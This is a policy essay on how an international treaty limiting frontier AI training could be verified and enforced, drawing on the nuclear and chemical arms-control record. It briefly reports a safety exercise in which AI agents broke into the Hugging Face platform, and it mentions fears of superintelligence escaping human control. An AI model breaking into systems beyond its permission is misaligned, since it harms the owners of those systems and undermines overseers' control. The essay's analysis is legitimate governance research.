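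These controls show how quickly one government can act, but they are not a penalty for breaking an agreement. They are less useful as a future threat because China is already subject to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). To use chips as an incentive, the United States would have to offer to sell better ones in return for compliance. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, Washington could replace broad export bans with narrower ones.

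A chip that reports what it is running could, in principle, also enforce the rules by refusing to run a forbidden program. Baker and colleagues are wary of combining reporting with enforcement because whoever controlled the mechanism could abuse it, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. That is a sensible safeguard, but if the violator is one of those parties, it can again veto enforcement.

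### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states could restrain one another without a treaty, through what it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps with physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to gain such a lead. The paper also argues that data centres are vulnerable enough to make the threat credible already.

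Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is poor. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off, but a government may not know how close a rival is to a decisive lead, or which step should trigger an attack. Sabotage might also only delay the rival's project. These objections seem strong. Better verification could partly answer the first by showing each side what the other was doing, but a side that learned it was behind might be more tempted to attack.

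Some treaty advocates also accept the use of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in *Time* that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025).

That paper argues the opposite, that an agreement might need hardly any enforcement. It treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather stop if it were sure the other had. If winning the race is as dangerous as losing it, a state gains nothing by cheating, so in Iklé's terms *G* is zero or less. Each side then needs proof that the other is complying, but not a threat of punishment.

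The main disagreement behind the proposals is more about beliefs than technology. If leaders agreed that superintelligence would probably escape human control, verification might be nearly enough. If they see it as a prize, some will cheat unless they fear the response. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November 2026 but said it had "some bad elements".

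### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he prefers to artificial intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers. Companies that train the most advanced models should have:

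- controls that monitor what the models can do, including whether they break into other computer systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor or single way of testing models, so companies could meet it by very different standards. An auditor who found a serious failure would report it to the company's board. The accord might still be a useful start, since an international agreement would need companies used to outside checks, but it covers only American companies and gives China nothing to verify.

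### Talks between the United States and China

Four days earlier, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

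Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely reason to use the planned US-China channel would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Reuters had reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. As of 17 November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

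Bessent said that month that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). That could eventually help an agreement, because inspectors need tests that both sides accept, but each country would still be testing its own models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks included this, VOA reported, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise would be very hard to check, because human involvement in a decision leaves much less evidence than a data centre does.

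Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). But at the summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the account given by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks but did not publicly propose inspections either.

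Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He believes that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to think it can catch up. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December and were expected to discuss AI regulation (*Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026)).

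## What the nuclear and chemical record implies for an AI agreement between great powers

Suppose the United States, China and most other countries sign an agreement that limits any training run to 10²⁴ operations. It copies the IAEA's procedure, in which a board of member states can refer a breach to the UN Security Council. A company with 4,000 H100 chips then secretly trains a model with twice the permitted computation. The run takes about twelve days, and the model already exists by the time inspectors prove the violation.

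What follows depends mainly on the company's home government. The table gives the closest historical case for each step.

| Step | Permanent member | Ally of a permanent member | State without a protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board judges | No precedent; many abstentions likely (Russia at the OPCW) | A finding, perhaps late and with many abstentions (Syria's reactor, 2011) | A quick finding (Iraq, 1991) |
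| The Council responds | Nobody proposes sanctions (Salisbury, 2018) | A veto (Syria, 2017) or weakened sanctions (Iran, 2006) | Nothing stands in the way (Iraq, 1991) |
| Governments act alone | Expulsions and national sanctions (Russia) | Oil sanctions (Iran, 2012) or bombing (Iran, 2025) | A bargain (Libya, 2003) or invasion (Iraq, 2003) |

### A permanent member breaks the limit

A board could outvote a permanent member of the Security Council, and good proof might encourage some governments to vote against one. Many would still abstain because they trade with the accused or rely on it for defence. In the Council, the accused would veto sanctions, so probably nobody would propose them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) also concludes from the nuclear record that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that AI rules prevent this.

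Other governments would then act alone. After the Salisbury poisoning, they expelled over 100 Russian diplomats within weeks, but the expulsions did not prevent the attack on Navalny. In an AI agreement, the other great power could also resume its own training.

The accused would be safer still under MIRI's draft treaty (Scher et al.). Its two-member Executive Council can answer a violation by ordering more monitoring, making the violator give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. But an accused member can veto both the finding and the penalty. The other member can still take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence, and all parties promise not to treat such actions as provocations. A nuclear power that had just lost a data centre to a missile would be unlikely to keep that promise.

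### An ally breaks it

If the company's home government is an ally of Russia or China, the board would probably still find a breach, as it did with Syria's reactor. Russia or China could then veto sanctions or agree only to mild ones. China accepted sanctions on North Korea only after a nuclear test. The AI equivalent of that test might be an accident or attack caused by a dangerous model, and sanctions would come too late to prevent it.

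An American ally that violated an AI agreement might never face a vote, just as South Korea never did in 2004. The United States could still press the ally privately by threatening to withhold chips, which might well work better than a resolution.

A veto in the Security Council does not prevent a military attack. Russia and China kept the panel of experts on Iran from continuing, but they did not stop the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. A small country with a powerful friend could therefore escape UN sanctions and still have its data centre bombed.

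### A state without a protector breaks it

An AI agreement would be easiest to enforce against a country with no protector and no chip industry, which would probably give in quickly because it could not replace its suppliers. The precedents are weaker than they look, though. When the IAEA Board found Iraq in non-compliance in 1991, the UN Security Council had already imposed an embargo over Kuwait. Romania and Libya admitted their violations, and the Council took no action against them.

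A government found to have trained a banned model would then have to prove that it had deleted the model. Inspectors could watch engineers wipe the files but could not show that nobody had kept a copy. Iraq faced a similar problem after it secretly destroyed weapons in 1991, and the gaps in its records helped the case for war twelve years later. An agreement should therefore specify in advance what evidence of deletion is enough. Otherwise a government that had complied could remain under suspicion for years.

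### Where better proof would help

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of nuclear, chemical, biological and export-control agreements, concludes that verification is essential for judging compliance. Better proof would have helped most where governments had honest doubts. In 2011, several members of the IAEA Board thought "very likely" was too weak a basis for a finding against Syria. Any government with enough chips could check an AI computation by re-running part of it, which would answer that objection better than an inference from satellite pictures.

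A confirmed AI violation should also be easier to attribute than the use of a chemical weapon. OPCW laboratories identified tear gas in Ukrainian trenches, but the inspectors had no mandate to say who had dropped it. A declared data centre has a known address and owner. Rented chips complicate this, because a company in one country can hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The research ban in the MIRI draft covers this situation by making each state responsible for stopping the part that happens on its territory. A limit on training runs could use the same rule.

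Chip logs might most help a government that had done nothing wrong. In 2003 Iraq could not prove that it had no banned weapons, while complete logs from a country's chips could show that none of its declared sites had broken the limit. But chip failures and power cuts can leave gaps in the logs. If the agreement does not say how much missing data is normal, an accuser could treat a week's lost logs as evidence of a violation, as American and British officials did with Iraq's missing bombs. Logs also cannot disprove a charge that a country has hidden other chips.

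### Where it would not

Proof of a violation cannot prevent a permanent member of the UN Security Council from vetoing a response, because the member does not have to justify its vote. Russia kept finding new objections to the evidence on chemical weapons use in Syria.

An AI agreement cannot stop a state from leaving, as North Korea left the NPT in 2003. A government that expected inspectors to prove a violation might leave before they finished.

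After a military strike, even excellent monitoring would stop. Sensors in a bombed building send no data, and a country at war has good reason to move its surviving chips and keep their location secret. The IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in this way. Chips would be easier to move, since they are not radioactive and have many ordinary uses.

### How AI differs

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a country would have to respond to a secret advance. In its example, two powers pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the country behind starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips, so if it starts cheating 24 months into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months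 in this example, the agreement is no longer worth keeping, because monitoring good enough to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the pause.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months. If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts, but they make a useful comparison with the nuclear cases:

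| Response | Time it took |
|---|---|
| North Korea, finding to first Council sanctions | 13 years 6 months |
| Iran, finding in 2005 to first Council sanctions | 15 months |
| Iran, finding in 2025 to referral | 15 months |
| Iran, notification to snapback in 2025 | 30 days |

Only snapback would have been fast enough. MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for the inquiry. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order to inspect. The draft sets no deadline for the political decision, which was the slow part in most of the nuclear cases.

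In Gan's model, if one side cheats, the other restarts its own development. Iklé thought this kind of response too weak to deter cheating. It deters more strongly if both governments think an unrestricted race would be disastrous, because the cheater then loses the agreement's protection against one. But carrying out the threat brings back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. No accuser in the nuclear and chemical cases had a comparable option. Britain, for example, had no use for nerve agents of its own.

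Models are also much easier to copy than bombs. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Bombing the data centre would not destroy a copy kept elsewhere. The violator would still need many chips to run the model for millions of users, so controlling chips would limit the use of any surviving copy.

The concentrated supply of chips is the main reason for optimism. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). If a country's chip stock would otherwise double every six months, as Gan assumes, a year without deliveries leaves it with a quarter of the chips it would have had. The nuclear cases suggest that such leverage works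 best when governments hold it before a violation.

However, only the United States and its allies have this leverage, so China cannot use it against them. It also does not affect chips already delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. The 4,000 chips in the example would use less power than that, so inspectors might never have found the site if the company had hidden it.

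### Reversing the veto

Snapback is the only design in these cases that has legally overcome a veto. Under it, UN sanctions on Iran returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could apply the same principle to chip sales without involving the Council. The United States would license better chips to China while inspectors confirmed that China was complying, and the licences would lapse after a proven breach unless both governments agreed to keep them.

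The objection to letting licences lapse after an alleged breach is that it gives great power to whoever can start the procedure. Under resolution 2231, one state only had to "believe" that Iran had seriously failed to comply to begin restoring UN sanctions. An American president could likewise allege a breach to win a trade dispute, and China would have little reason to accept the bargain after seeing the United States leave the Iran deal while Iran was complying. To reduce this risk, the agreement could require inspectors to confirm a breach before licences lapse. China would also want something of similar value that it could withhold from the United States.

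A reversed veto also needs a rule for ending the penalty, or the accused will have as little reason to comply as Iraq had in the 1990s. Automatic expiry after a year of clean inspections would help. But no voting rule can make a great power enforce a penalty it rejects. Russia and China, for example, refused to recognise the sanctions that snapback restored.

### Penalties fixed in advance

The idea of punishing violations without allowing a veto dates back to at least June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that he wanted "condign punishments" for violations, which no state could avoid by a veto, and that other delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". A later text, in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand,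 would have had the treaty define both the crimes and the punishments, and no government could then have used a veto to block the punishments.

The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained on the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, refused to give them up until adequate controls were in place. Rivals would be just as suspicious of a country leading in AI that asked them to accept automatic penalties.

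Goldschmidt revived the idea sixty years later for states that the Board found in non-compliance, and the American analyst Bennett Ramberg proposed a much harsher version. *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (Ford, 2009) describes Ramberg's timetable. A state that had refused to correct a breach would lose all international trade in the third week and commercial flights in the fifth, then face a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth.

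Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, sympathised with the aim but worried that an automatic rule would move the real decision from the Council to the IAEA's Board. The Council normally needs the consent of all its permanent members to act, but under an automatic rule it would act unless they all agreed to stop it. Ford had attended the Board's meetings on Iran from 2003 and thought the Board too politicised for such power. He also doubted that permanent members would ever give up their vetoes. Russia and China gave up theirs six years later, but only for Iran, for ten years and without setting a precedent.

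Automatic penalties for AI would concentrate power in the same way. A numerical limit leaves a board less to argue about than a word like "non-compliance", but someone has to set the number. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency, and the change can stand for thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. If penalties were automatic, that one official could make a lawful training run punishable overnight. Applying penalties only to runs that broke the limit in force when they began would guard against this.

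Ford also warned that a violator should not be able to "cure" a breach merely by letting inspectors into the secret plant they had caught it building, because the violator would keep the plant. A company that trained an illegal model and then accepted monitoring would likewise keep the model. A useful penalty would have to take away that gain by making the company delete the model and lose the use of its chips for a time.

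Fixing penalties early would at least capture whatever agreement exists when governments sign. They can change their minds later, as Russia did about sanctions on North Korea. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that fixed penalties may be unnecessary, because leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI developers would probably be worried enough to punish others. That may be true at signing, but the worry may not last. Ford thought modest measures, such as extra inspection rights after a finding, had the best chance. A temporary halt to chip deliveries might also be acceptable.

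### Powers held by the treaty body

The IAEA and the OPCW can withdraw technical help or voting rights, but losing these matters little to a determined violator. An AI body could withdraw something more valuable, the use of AI chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests chips that need a licence to keep running, which an authority could revoke after a breach. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a remote "kill switch". The IAEA's founders had a similar idea for nuclear material.

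This design raises the most serious worry about concentrated power. Whoever controlled the licences could switch off the chips that ran a country's banks and hospitals. Several countries could share control, but the rules for sharing bring back the veto. Suppose the chips stop each month unless enough key-holders approve another month:

| Key-holders | Approvals needed | Who can keep a violator's chips running | Who can switch off an innocent key-holder |
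|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The violator alone | Nobody else |
| 2 | 2 | Both together | The other one alone |
| 5 | 3 | The violator and two others | Any three of the others |

If only the United States and China hold keys, either a violator can block its own shutdown or each country can shut down the other. Adding key-holders allows a compromise, but a violator with two loyal allies would still avoid being shut down.

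Scher and colleagues respond to the broader charge that their treaty would enable authoritarian rule. They accept that officials could misuse chip tracking and researcher monitoring, but argue that without a treaty perhaps one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer some control to none, but it does not show that any particular authority would be safe. A body with power only over large training clusters would be easier to trust than one that could shut down every chip. The MIRI draft leaves out kill switches, though Scher and colleagues mention them as an option.

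### Exit clauses that keep obligations alive

Proposals differ widely on how a state could leave:

| Proposal | Notice | What the leaving state must do |
|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) | 6 months | Explain the extraordinary events behind its decision |
| MIRI's draft (2025) | 12 months | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |
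| Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | 4 months | Cite extraordinary circumstances |

Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. Finke also argues that states are more likely to cheat if they cannot leave lawfully, and that a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

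North Korea kept its plutonium and its plants when it left the NPT. The better lesson from this is that an AI agreement should be hard to leave. But a government that has decided to build a forbidden AI will not hand over its chips when it withdraws. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest, as one option, that parties could place key equipment in other countries, which could seize it if the owner left. That could work for smaller members, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China placing its best data centres under foreign control.

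An obligation that outlasts withdrawal has some use even if the departing state ignores it. Goldschmidt wanted states found in non-compliance to accept inspection agreements that would survive withdrawal from the NPT. The UN Security Council never required this. Ford, in a later article, wrote that the failure to deter withdrawal had "not been due to a lack of ideas". In an AI agreement, a clause that survived withdrawal would at least stop a violator from claiming that leaving had made its conduct lawful, and the other parties could agree in advance to stop selling it chips.

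### Keeping inspection data away from military planners

American intelligence used UN inspections in Iraq for its own purposes, and Iran now says that reporting where its uranium is would help its enemies bomb it. MIRI's draft agreement would make this problem worse. Its technical body must give the United States and China all its information unfiltered, including its registers and inspection results. Another article permits military strikes on AI hardware. Each power would receive a detailed list of the other's chips, and smaller members would know that both powers had the registers.

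Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on checking the evidence for themselves, and the nuclear record supports that expectation. The IAEA's best leads on North Korea and Syria came from governments, so an inspection body that withheld evidence from its strongest members might lose their help. Those members could also suspect it of hiding a breach.

Keeping a site's location separate from data on its activity is easier for AI than for uranium, at least in part. Inspectors could give governments the total computation at each site under a code, while keeping addresses and building plans within the agency. If the figures showed a breach, inspectors would release the site's location to the board. Governments would still find the largest data centres by satellite, so this secrecy would matter most for small sites and for chips that a country had moved during a crisis. A promise not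 to attack inspected sites would give governments another reason to declare them, although a government that planned to attack anyway might break the promise.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some specialists think the comparison between nuclear and AI governance is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that it raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) also rejects the model, but calls the IAEA "extraordinarily successful in its safeguarding", with Iraq as the exception. That verdict looks generous now that uranium has been discovered in Syria and inspectors have lost track of Iran's. A historical essay, RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, points out that no event like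 Hiroshima has demonstrated the danger of AI, though it doubts that Hiroshima alone persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

These are good reasons to expect that an AI agreement will be harder to negotiate, and it may need different inspections. They matter less after a breach, because the Council's voting rules are the same whether the subject is uranium, sarin or chips, and governments protect their allies in all three cases.

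A stronger sceptical point is that most of the cases here concern small or middling states that larger ones were trying to restrain. An agreement between the United States and China would look more like the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which relied on each side's ability to respond in kind. That record is mixed. The Soviet Union dismantled its radar at Krasnoyarsk, which breached the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, without a Council vote. The United States left the same treaty in 2002, saying it prevented defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia later suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and accused the United States of breaking it. Finke notes that the treaty has since expired.
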